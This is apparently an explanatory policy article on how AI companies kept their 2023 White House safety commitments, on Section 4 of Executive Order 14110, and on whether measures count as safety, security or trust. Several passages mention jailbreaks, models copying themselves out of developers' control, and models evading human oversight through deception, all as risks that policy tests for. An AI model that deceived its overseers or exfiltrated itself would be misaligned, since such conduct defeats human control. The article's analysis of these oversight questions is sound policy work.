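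The zero for helping citizens understand AI reflects the scoring method more than the companies' conduct. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact, which the commitment also listed.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July and September groups had both had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, which suggests that signing early was not enough.

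### What the low security scores mean

The published paper gives two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. In the score sheet that Wang and colleagues released, Palantir gets all three points by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The average is 22.9% with those points and 16.7% without them. The lower figure is the better one to use because it fits the paper's statements that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, and because leaving Palantir out entirely gives a similar average of about 18%. Weight protection ranks last among the eight commitments whichever figure is used.

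OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. Anthropic was the only company to disclose an insider-risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described controls on who could access the model weights.

Companies have good reason not to describe their defences, since the details could help thieves, and these companies had never promised to publish them. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company's security could be excellent or terrible. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could undermine security, but they argue that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three points, so the others could probably reveal more without much risk. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show which of the silent companies were careless.

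The default points may also have been awarded inconsistently. The promise covered only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, which left much less to steal after release, yet it scored zero while Palantir got full marks. Full marks would have been wrong for Meta too, because it still had to protect its models before release, and a yes-or-no score can't represent a partial obligation well.

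The score for rewarding people who report flaws is probably too low. Wang and colleagues scored new bounties and additions to an existing programme separately, although either would keep the promise. Google and Meta had each done one, so they got only 50%. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise. Companies also have less excuse for secrecy here, because a bounty works better the more people hear about it.

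These scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies also had commercial reasons to test their models and protect their weights. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to clarify what they had done differently. They praised Anthropic for a web page listing the actions it has taken on each of its public commitments, but did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had kept those commitments.

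### Earlier checks, in 2024

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each promise, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer quoted in the magazine, considered the companies "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI, according to Hindi's *Hickok* (2024).

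In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta responded that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

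Stein-Perlman's findings also cast doubt on one of the perfect scores. He criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its bounty programme. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for outside reporting, partly on the ground that it had expanded the programme to include model issues, citing a 2023 OpenAI document. They can't both be right about the same programme in mid-2024. Relying on companies' own descriptions is most likely to cause errors in cases like this, where a programme's scope matters more than its existence.

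The evidence on testing was also limited. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Asking only whether a company red-teams its models would not reveal this. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, the privacy group, complained that outsiders didn't know what companies were testing for or what they had found.

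Miller reported in November 2024 that the companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments, while some former employees and board members took their concerns to US lawmakers (*We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*).

### What had changed by 2026

Later assessments cover some of the same practices but use different criteria, so their grades do not show whether compliance with the 2023 text rose or fell. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the four that had signed the White House commitments, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google (through its lab Google DeepMind) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Grades were also low in the previous edition, as Kulp reported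 in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025).

All four companies gave outsiders access to their latest models before release. OpenAI's testers for GPT-5.5 included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the US AI Safety Institute has been called since June 2025. The Future of Life Institute also lists the UK institute as a tester of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but it names no government tester for Google's or Meta's model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with visible government testing, are also the two that got the point for sharing information with government in 2024. This may understate the extent of government testing, because some government testers prefer to keep their findings private.

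Meta has closed one of the gaps from 2024. Its safety report for Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship, covers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. However, none of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations for its flagship model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using it widely internally. That is consistent with the 2023 promise, which applied to public releases, but it leaves any danger from internal use untested by outsiders.

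State law is starting to replace the companies' voluntary 2023 promises on third-party evaluation. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, not all of them yet in force, require large developers to disclose how far third parties were involved in evaluating a new frontier model. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028.

Bounty programmes have improved where they were weakest. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on five biology questions. Both programmes are narrow and require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so the public may never learn what they found. Google's programme is open to almost anyone and pays up to $20,000. The evidence on Meta is contradictory. The Future of Life Institute says in its index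 that Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, but elsewhere in the same index it describes the programme for Meta AI as restricted to privacy and security issues.

The promise to protect model weights, which had the lowest score in 2024, is still the one the public is least able to check, and outsiders know little more about it than they did then. The Future of Life Institute did not try to grade how well companies protect their weights because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. It looked instead at how companies assess the cyber risks that their models create.

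The experts were most critical of a retreat from newer promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. None of the eight commitments of 2023 mentioned a pause, so dropping a pledge to pause does not breach them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, made the more serious charge that companies now plan to release new systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. If he is right, they have abandoned the duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, which the White House stated above the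 list of safety promises.

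## How did Executive Order 14110 rearrange the measures?

The title of Biden's executive order includes all three adjectives, but the order combines safety and security in one section and has no section on trust. The White House spread July's trust measures over several sections, mostly those on civil rights, consumers, privacy and innovation, but put the labelling of AI content in the section on safety and security.

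### The layout of the order

After three opening sections on purpose, principles and definitions, the White House gave each of its eight principles a section of instructions:

- Section 4: safety and security
- Section 5: innovation and competition
- Section 6: workers
- Section 7: equity and civil rights
- Section 8: consumers, patients, passengers and students
- Section 9: privacy
- Section 10: the federal government's own use of AI
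- Section 11: American leadership abroad

Officials explained the order to the public in much the same way. The White House's fact sheet from the day of the signing, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists watermarking under "New Standards for AI Safety and Security", next to testing and biological risks. Privacy, civil rights and consumer protection have their own headings.

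Of the eight principles, only the one on civil rights mentions trust. In it, Biden wrote that the country must hold those who develop and deploy AI to standards against unlawful discrimination and abuse, and that only then could Americans "trust AI to advance civil rights, civil liberties, equity, and justice for all". The order thus makes trust depend on someone holding companies accountable, whereas in July companies were supposed to earn it.

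The first principle, that AI must be "safe and secure", calls for testing before use, monitoring after release and resilience against misuse. The dangers it names are all security risks, relating to biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers", and it does not list accidents or unwanted behaviour in the same way. The order does not define "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy", so the best guide to what the drafters meant by safety and security is the work they assigned in Section 4.

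### What Section 4 asked for

Section 4 of the order has eight parts. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, counts 27 requirements in the section, involving more than 30 federal bodies.

**Standards and tests (4.1).** NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing AI and for red-teaming it. It also had to write a generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework and a companion to its guide on secure software development, and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, chemical, biological or infrastructure threats. Biden wanted those tools to work on near-future models as well as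 existing ones. Section 4.1 did not oblige any company to follow NIST's guidelines.

**Company reporting (4.2).** This part contains the order's main demands on AI companies. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. They had to report on an ongoing basis about:

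- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

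Section 4.2 required companies to report tests, which is weaker than requiring them to run tests. Until NIST finished its guidance, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain subjects, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. The section also gave Commerce no power to stop a release after a bad result. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that these measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy" before release, but reports could alert officials to a danger and could not ensure that a system was safe.

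Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making cloud computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Biden (2023) told Congress that the authority for these rules came from a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers during a declared national emergency.

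*Decoding the White House AI Executive Order’s Achievements*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, asks how a cloud company could tell whether a model was dangerous without inspecting its customers' data. It describes a trade-off: a rule based only on the amount of computing protects customers' privacy better but is a poor guide to risk, while a more precise rule would require more surveillance.

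Under section 4.3, agencies responsible for critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and banking had to assess every year whether AI made those sectors more vulnerable to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks". The assessments covered both safety and security. The Department of Homeland Security was to work NIST's framework into its guidelines for infrastructure operators, and officials then had 240 days to take steps towards making suitable parts mandatory. This was one of the few places in the order where Biden moved towards binding rules for private companies.

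The Department of Homeland Security also had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of outside experts. Although the board's name included "safety", its task was to advise on "security, resilience, and incident response". The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

Section 4.4 gave Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its report to the president had to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing the models concerned. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

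Most of Section 4.4 is about synthetic DNA and similar molecules, which laboratories can order from specialist suppliers and which a malicious customer might use to build a pathogen. The White House science office was to write a framework for screening orders and the people placing them. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Biden could put pressure on suppliers this way without regulating them directly, and the July commitments contain nothing comparable.

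**Synthetic content (4.5).** The Department of Commerce had to study ways of labelling, detecting and authenticating AI-generated content, and then write guidance on them.

**Openly available weights (4.6).** In July, companies had deliberately kept their freedom to publish model weights. Biden did not restrict that freedom in October either. He told Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits and send him recommendations within 270 days. The order mentions both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as people removing a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI objected to the sharp line between open and closed models, because people can also strip the safeguards from some closed models quite easily.

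Section 4.7 covers the large amounts of data the federal government publishes, some of which could help train a model to design weapons. A data set that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others, so agencies had to review their data before and after release. The text calls this work "security reviews", although the section's title refers to "Safe Release".

**National security (4.8).** White House staff had 270 days to draft the National Security Memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. It had to cover AI in military and intelligence work, including how adversaries might use it, and require risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's "rights or safety".

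Most of this work concerns people who attack or misuse AI systems. Accidents come up mainly in the infrastructure assessments, and a model's own unwanted behaviour mainly in the reporting rules and the definition they depend on.

### Which models companies had to report

The White House defined a dual-use foundation model as one that:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means finding patterns in the data without human-written labels
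- has at least tens of billions of parameters, another word for weights
- is useful in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The definition gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It might also permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with these abilities meets the definition even if the developer has added safeguards to stop customers from using those abilities.

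The example about human control does not fit the usual meaning of security, because the danger could come from the AI system itself with no hostile person involved. The wording could also cover a person who uses a model to escape oversight, but it more naturally describes a model that deceives its own operators. The drafters therefore treated loss of control over AI as a serious risk, comparable to weapons and cyberattacks. They were less thorough when they listed the test results that companies had to report before NIST's guidance was ready, since they included self-replication but not deception.

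It's hard to know what a model can do before training it, so the order also used thresholds based on computing. Commerce was to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting rules applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- any computing cluster in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, and network connections of over 100 gigabits per second

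An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The first threshold is a total for the whole of training, while the third is a speed. Dividing the total by the speed gives the time a threshold cluster would need to train a threshold model:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds

A million seconds is about 11.6 days. Real clusters don't reach their theoretical maximum speed because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, for example, the same training would take about 29 days. At full speed, the cluster would pass the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

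Probably no existing model exceeded the main threshold when Biden signed the order. Harris and Jaikaran cited an estimate that 10²⁶ operations was more than anyone had used to train a model. Stanford HAI gave an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and called this "just shy" of the threshold, although it is only about a fifth of 10²⁶. Like the July commitments, the rule targeted the next generation of models, but a company can count operations more easily than it can judge whether a model is "overall more powerful", the wording used in the commitments.

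Stanford HAI noted that the White House did not explain why it had chosen computing power as the test, or why it had set the figure at 10²⁶. That figure had appeared earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Stanford HAI's main objection was that computing power measures investment better than danger. It said AI systems for discovering toxic chemicals or predicting protein structures, for example, could do much greater harm despite needing far less computing power to train.

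The lower biological threshold partly answers this objection, but it doesn't cover small chemistry models. It also fits awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a specialised biology model might have too few parameters or too narrow a use to qualify. The better defence of the thresholds is that they are practical. A company can estimate its computing before training starts, so it knows early whether it has to report, and Commerce could change the numbers as evidence about risk improved.

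### From July to October

| Measure | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Safety | Safety and security (4.1 and 4.2) |
| Sharing information with government | Safety | Safety and security (4.2) |
| Protecting model weights | Security | Safety and security (4.2) |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Security | No counterpart |
| Watermarking and provenance | Trust | Safety and security (4.5) |
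| Public reports on models | Trust | No direct counterpart |
| Bias and discrimination | Trust, and a red-teaming subject under safety | Civil rights (7), with parts in 8 |
| Privacy | Trust | Privacy (9) |
| Using AI against cyber threats | Trust | Safety and security (4.3) |
| Climate, health and science | Trust | Innovation (5) |

**Red-teaming** became partly compulsory because companies above the threshold had to report their results. The October list of required results, which applied until NIST issued guidance, covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. It omits bias, chemical weapons and radiological weapons, all of which the White House had included in July. NIST could have restored them in its guidance, since the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. But for the first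 months at least, the compulsory part of red-teaming was mostly about security.

Protection of model weights had been the first promise under security. In October, the order put it in Section 4.2, "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI". That title does not contain the word "secure", so an official looking for security measures by heading could have missed it. The same section treats stronger "model security" as one example of a measure taken to meet "safety objectives".

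Like the July promise, the order set no minimum standard for protecting weights, but it required companies to describe their protections to the government. This would have let officials see what Wang and colleagues later could not.

Watermarking and provenance moved furthest, from trust to safety and security. In its fact sheet, the White House presented labelling as protection from "AI-enabled fraud and deception", which treats it as a security measure against hostile people who use AI to deceive others. The order also kept the earlier reason, trust, by saying that agencies should label official content to strengthen "public confidence" in it.

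Biden's October order also gave the government the work of marking AI output, which companies had promised in July to do for their own systems. Commerce had 240 days to report on existing methods and another 180 to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their content. That put the last deadline on 21 June 2025, five months after Biden's term ended.

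The October measure extended to text, which the July promise had left out. It also covered ways to stop generative AI from producing sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. Stanford HAI supported studying the methods before requiring them, because watermarking was still immature, especially for text.

The order has no real equivalent for two of the July promises. It does not ask companies to reward outsiders who find flaws or require them to publish anything about their models. Test results would go to the government, but not necessarily to the public. Stanford HAI criticised the order for making little progress on transparency, and contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act and the G7 code of conduct.

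### Where bias, consumers and privacy went

The White House treated bias mainly as a matter of civil rights law. In Section 7, it asked the Attorney General for a report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to predictive policing. It told the health and agriculture departments to address automated decisions about public benefits, including people's ability to appeal to a human. It also told the labour department to write guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to write guidance on tenant screening.

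Section 8, on consumers, mostly covers particular industries. The Department of Health and Human Services had to set up a task force and a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI. Biden gave the transport and education departments smaller tasks and encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against AI-generated robocalls.

Section 9, on privacy, focused on the government's own behaviour. The budget office was to examine how agencies buy and use personal information, including from data brokers. NIST was to write guidelines on differential privacy, a way of sharing facts about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about one person in it. Biden called on Congress to pass a law setting privacy rules for companies.

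Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) found that 90% of the requirements in Section 4 had fixed deadlines, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% for privacy. Earlier research by the same team on AI orders had found that agencies carried out tasks with deadlines considerably more often, or at least did so in ways that outsiders could verify. In their first analysis of the order, the researchers suggested that the gap might reflect how far national security, and bioweapons in particular, had driven the recent debate.

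That is plausible, but there is also a legal explanation. Several of the agencies that protect consumers are independent regulators, which the order's definition of "agency" excludes. Biden only "encouraged" them to act, without deadlines. The size of the gap also depends on which tasks are counted. Harris and Jaikaran listed only tasks with a definite product or due date, and all nine civil rights tasks on their list have deadlines.

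### How often the order uses the formula

The full text, in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), contains surprisingly few instances of the formula:

| Phrase | Times in the text | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | 4, plus the title | All in Section 4.1(a) |
| "Safety, security, and trustworthiness" | 1 | Section 4.1(a) |
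| "Safety and security" | 6 | Two headings, the name of the advisory board, and three mentions of guidelines or principles |
| "AI safety" | 5 | Three of them continue "and security" |

All five uses of the full formula are in the instructions to NIST, where they describe the purpose of its guidelines and test environments. The formula does not determine which companies must report or what they must report. Deleting "trustworthy" from those instructions would not have changed any deadline or any company's duties, though NIST might have understood its task more narrowly.

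"AI safety" appears without "and security" only twice in the order, once in the health department's "AI safety program" for clinical errors and once in the part on openly available weights, which mentions AI safety research as a possible benefit of publishing them. People describing the order used "safety" more broadly. The White House described its work on standards, infrastructure and weapons risks as advancing "the field of AI safety", and Stanford HAI labelled all of Section 4 "Safety".

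Outside Section 4, the drafters tended to pair "safe" with "responsible", calling for "safe, responsible" AI in healthcare, "safe, responsible, and nondiscriminatory" AI in education and "safe, responsible, and rights-affirming" AI abroad. "Safe" was the more flexible word because it could describe a hospital's software as easily as a frontier model.

### Objections at the time

The main legal objection was to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a 73-year-old national security law. A House subcommittee held a hearing on "White House Overreach on AI" on 21 March 2024, the day the UN adopted its AI resolution. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called this use of the law "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal". She said the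 new powers had no logical end date. She also did not want companies to give sensitive data to the Commerce Department, whose email had been seriously hacked the year before.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued more specifically at the hearing that the Act is about production, and that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. Biden had earlier used the Act to increase vaccine production and ease a shortage of baby formula, where the link to supply was obvious. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute added that Congress had not clearly delegated the power to regulate AI. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the reporting rule a violation of developers' privacy and property rights.

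Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the president had an obligation to act because Congress was doing nothing about AI. This is a reasonable political defence, but it does not answer Chilson, since a president gains no legal power when Congress fails to pass a law. Biden gave a better answer in the order, where he wrote that the reports would "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. If the armed forces and power companies will depend on AI, the government has some reason to ask whether the supply is reliable and whether anyone could steal or sabotage it. This may also be why the title of Section 4.2 uses "reliable" where one would expect "secure". The argument is stronger for weight protection and cyber risks than for, say, a model's ability to copy itself.

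Mace also objected that developers would have to tell the government if they were "even considering" a new AI system (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). The rule did cover plans, as she said, but it applied only to companies that had demonstrated an intent to develop a potential dual-use foundation model, and its threshold was higher than any known model had reached. Very few companies could have met both conditions.

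Other critics objected to the order's size. Chilson counted 136 requirements and called it the longest regulatory executive order in history. The Republican majority complained of "heavy-handed industry controls" in the House Oversight Committee's summary of the hearing, *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* (2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that American success against China was not guaranteed. Most of the requirements fell on federal agencies, however, so their number is a poor measure of the burden on companies. Lynne Parker, a former head of the government's National AI Initiative Office, made a stronger version of the complaint. Stanford HAI quoted her as calling the order "paradoxical" because it demanded rapid action while acknowledging that the government lacked people with the expertise to take it.

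Critics also disagreed about what had motivated the order. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, saw it as a response to broad "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while Stanford HAI emphasised national security. The order's civil rights and labour sections support Mercatus's view, but the compulsory reporting that Mercatus objected to was almost entirely about security, which fits Stanford HAI's.

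Some people who wanted stronger safeguards found fault with the drafting. In *On the Executive Order*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found most of the order competent but called its definition of AI "terrible". He thought it would cover many ordinary systems and might miss some dangerous ones. The White House had taken the definition from an existing statute, which at least kept the order consistent with the law. The definition's breadth mattered less for companies because their reporting duties depended on the much narrower definition of a dual-use foundation model.

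The order's greatest weakness was that a later president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", as Stanford HAI pointed out within days of the signing. The institute's researchers later suggested that the White House had set tight deadlines partly to get as much done as possible before Biden's first term ended. Of the requirements with fixed deadlines, 94% were due by 29 October 2024, a week before the presidential election.

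## Can these measures be sorted cleanly into safety, security and trust?

Only some of the 2023 measures clearly fit just one of the three words. Protecting model weights counts as security under almost any published definition, and checking whether a model can copy itself counts as safety under most. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can count as either safety or security, depending on whether one asks who causes the harm or who suffers it.

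### Two tests

The usual test for telling safety from security is whether the harm is intentional. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. It defines security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

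They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the numbers match. This catches accidents, but an eavesdropper named Eve could change the message and attach a new checksum that matches. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob know. Noise and Eve can both leave Bob with a wrong message, but protecting against them requires different methods.

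The difference also affects how engineers measure risk, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain. If *L* is the loss that a design causes, the two goals are roughly:

- safety: minimise the average of *L* over the situations that people ordinarily create
- security: minimise the maximum of *L* over the attacks that an adversary could try

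Suppose a fault appears by accident in one conversation in a million. A chatbot that has ten million conversations a day would show it about ten times daily, which may be tolerable if each case does little harm. But an attacker who learns what triggers the fault can produce it every time.

The other test is what a measure protects. Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a shorter version from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. The UK government drew a similar line in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which covered cyber risks to AI but not safety or cyber risks from AI.

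The intent test and the protection test often give the same result, since a typical accident hurts bystanders and a typical hacker attacks a system. They give different results for misuse, where a hostile person uses a working model to hurt someone else.

### Five measures under both tests

| Measure | Intent test: accident or attack? | Protection test: people or model? | Do the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
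| Red-teaming for help with biological weapons | Attack, so security | People, so safety | No |
| Red-teaming for self-replication | No outside attacker, so safety | People, so safety | Yes, on safety |
| Protecting model weights | Attack, so security | Model, so security | Yes, on security |
| Bounties for reported flaws | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw | For some flaws |
| Watermarking AI content | Security against fraud, safety against honest mix-ups | People, so safety | Only for honest mix-ups |

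A person who asks a model for help with biological weapons is hostile, but the potential victims are members of the public, and the model itself is not harmed. The definitions by Lin and colleagues don't clearly classify this case as either safety or security. Someone who gets a recipe from an unguarded model has not attacked its data, algorithms or operations, and the harm is intended, at least by the user.

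Lin and colleagues treat misuse as an overlap between safety and security. For chatbots, they place avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and defending against jailbreaks under security. A red team would therefore be testing safety when it asks a model directly for dangerous advice and security when it tries to trick the model into giving it.

Self-replication is a safety problem on both tests, because a model might copy itself without any outsider wanting it to. But a model pursuing its own goal begins to resemble an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) avoids this overlap by limiting security to malicious actors "other than the model itself". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) likewise lists autonomous replication under loss of control, separately from "system safety and security".

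Officials can still put the subject under security if they use the word broadly. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to the UK Parliament about the institute's mission, the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Some of the controls that stop thieves from taking a model's weights would also help stop a model from copying itself off its developer's servers.

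Both tests classify guarding model weights as security, but the reason for guarding them may be the public's safety. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, puts model theft under "security mitigations" and has a separate commitment on "safety mitigations". It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. A company would want to protect its property whether or not a more capable model was available, so the exemption makes sense only if the commitment is meant to protect the public.

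A bounty is a way of finding flaws, so whether it counts as a safety or a security measure depends on what people find. Under both tests, a bug that lets a hacker read other users' conversations is a security flaw, and a chatbot giving an honest patient the wrong dose is a safety flaw.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making advice people extract from chatbots is too crude to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard is part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if nobody gets hurt. They expect such failures to matter more as models become more capable and the same broken safeguard exposes more dangerous advice.

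A watermark that labels a picture as AI-made protects viewers, whether the person who shared it meant to deceive them or just didn't know where it came from. Lin and colleagues list watermarking as a security technique, but they mean a hidden mark in the model that helps its owner deal with theft.

Neither test puts any measure under "trust", because both sort dangers and trust is not a kind of danger. Most of the measures under that heading in July 2023 either address dangers that researchers put in other categories or let outsiders check on a company. Bias is one such danger, which Qi and colleagues count as a safety problem. Public reports on a model's tests and limits let outsiders check on a company, and the same report can contain evidence about both safety and security.

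### Other published definitions

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, define safety much more broadly than Lin and colleagues do. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, safety means preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security is the narrower task of protecting the system and its assets from attackers. Trustworthiness combines both with assurance practices such as testing and audits, which is closer to NIST's use of the word than to the White House's.

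If a criminal tricked an AI agent into transferring a customer's money, Lin and colleagues would call the trick a security breach that leads to a safety failure. Ghosh and colleagues would class the whole event as a safety problem and part of it as a security problem too. After several pages defining the two words, they use them interchangeably for the rest of their report, because they reason that both kinds of problem can harm users. This weakens the case for the distinction, at least for AI agents, which can act on other systems.

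*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as helping to ensure that AI behaves ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, and in line with human values. This definition covers much of what the White House had called trust. The report's definition of security includes accountability, which NIST had grouped with transparency.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) combines attacks on AI and harmful uses of AI in one category, "Security and Misuse", and puts unintentional failures elsewhere. Red-teaming for biological weapons is clearly a security measure under that scheme, but a safety measure under Ghosh and colleagues' umbrella definition. Some work has adopted Lin and colleagues' definition, including *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, but the definition has not become standard.

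The disagreement is older than modern AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

Practitioners described the same difficulty in February 2025, in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. They agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data, but they disagreed about safety. Some limited it to reliable behaviour, such as a self-driving car stopping at a red light, while others included bias, deepfakes and jailbreaks.

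Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against dividing problems too rigidly into bias and content. He worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Most officials would call nuclear secrets a security matter, so his example supports his point about overlap.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason why the sorting fails. Its example is a company rule that an AI agent needs approval for any refund above $50. The rule stops both a fraudster who manipulates the agent and an agent that makes an honest mistake. Whether it is a security rule or a safety rule depends on which risk one has in mind, not on its wording. The paper concludes that forcing each rule into one bin "obscures more than it clarifies".

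### A stolen model

Suppose a company has built a model that speaks in realistic voices and refuses to imitate real people. An employee copies the weights and sells them. The buyer removes the refusals, then uses the model to phone pensioners in their grandchildren's voices and ask for money.

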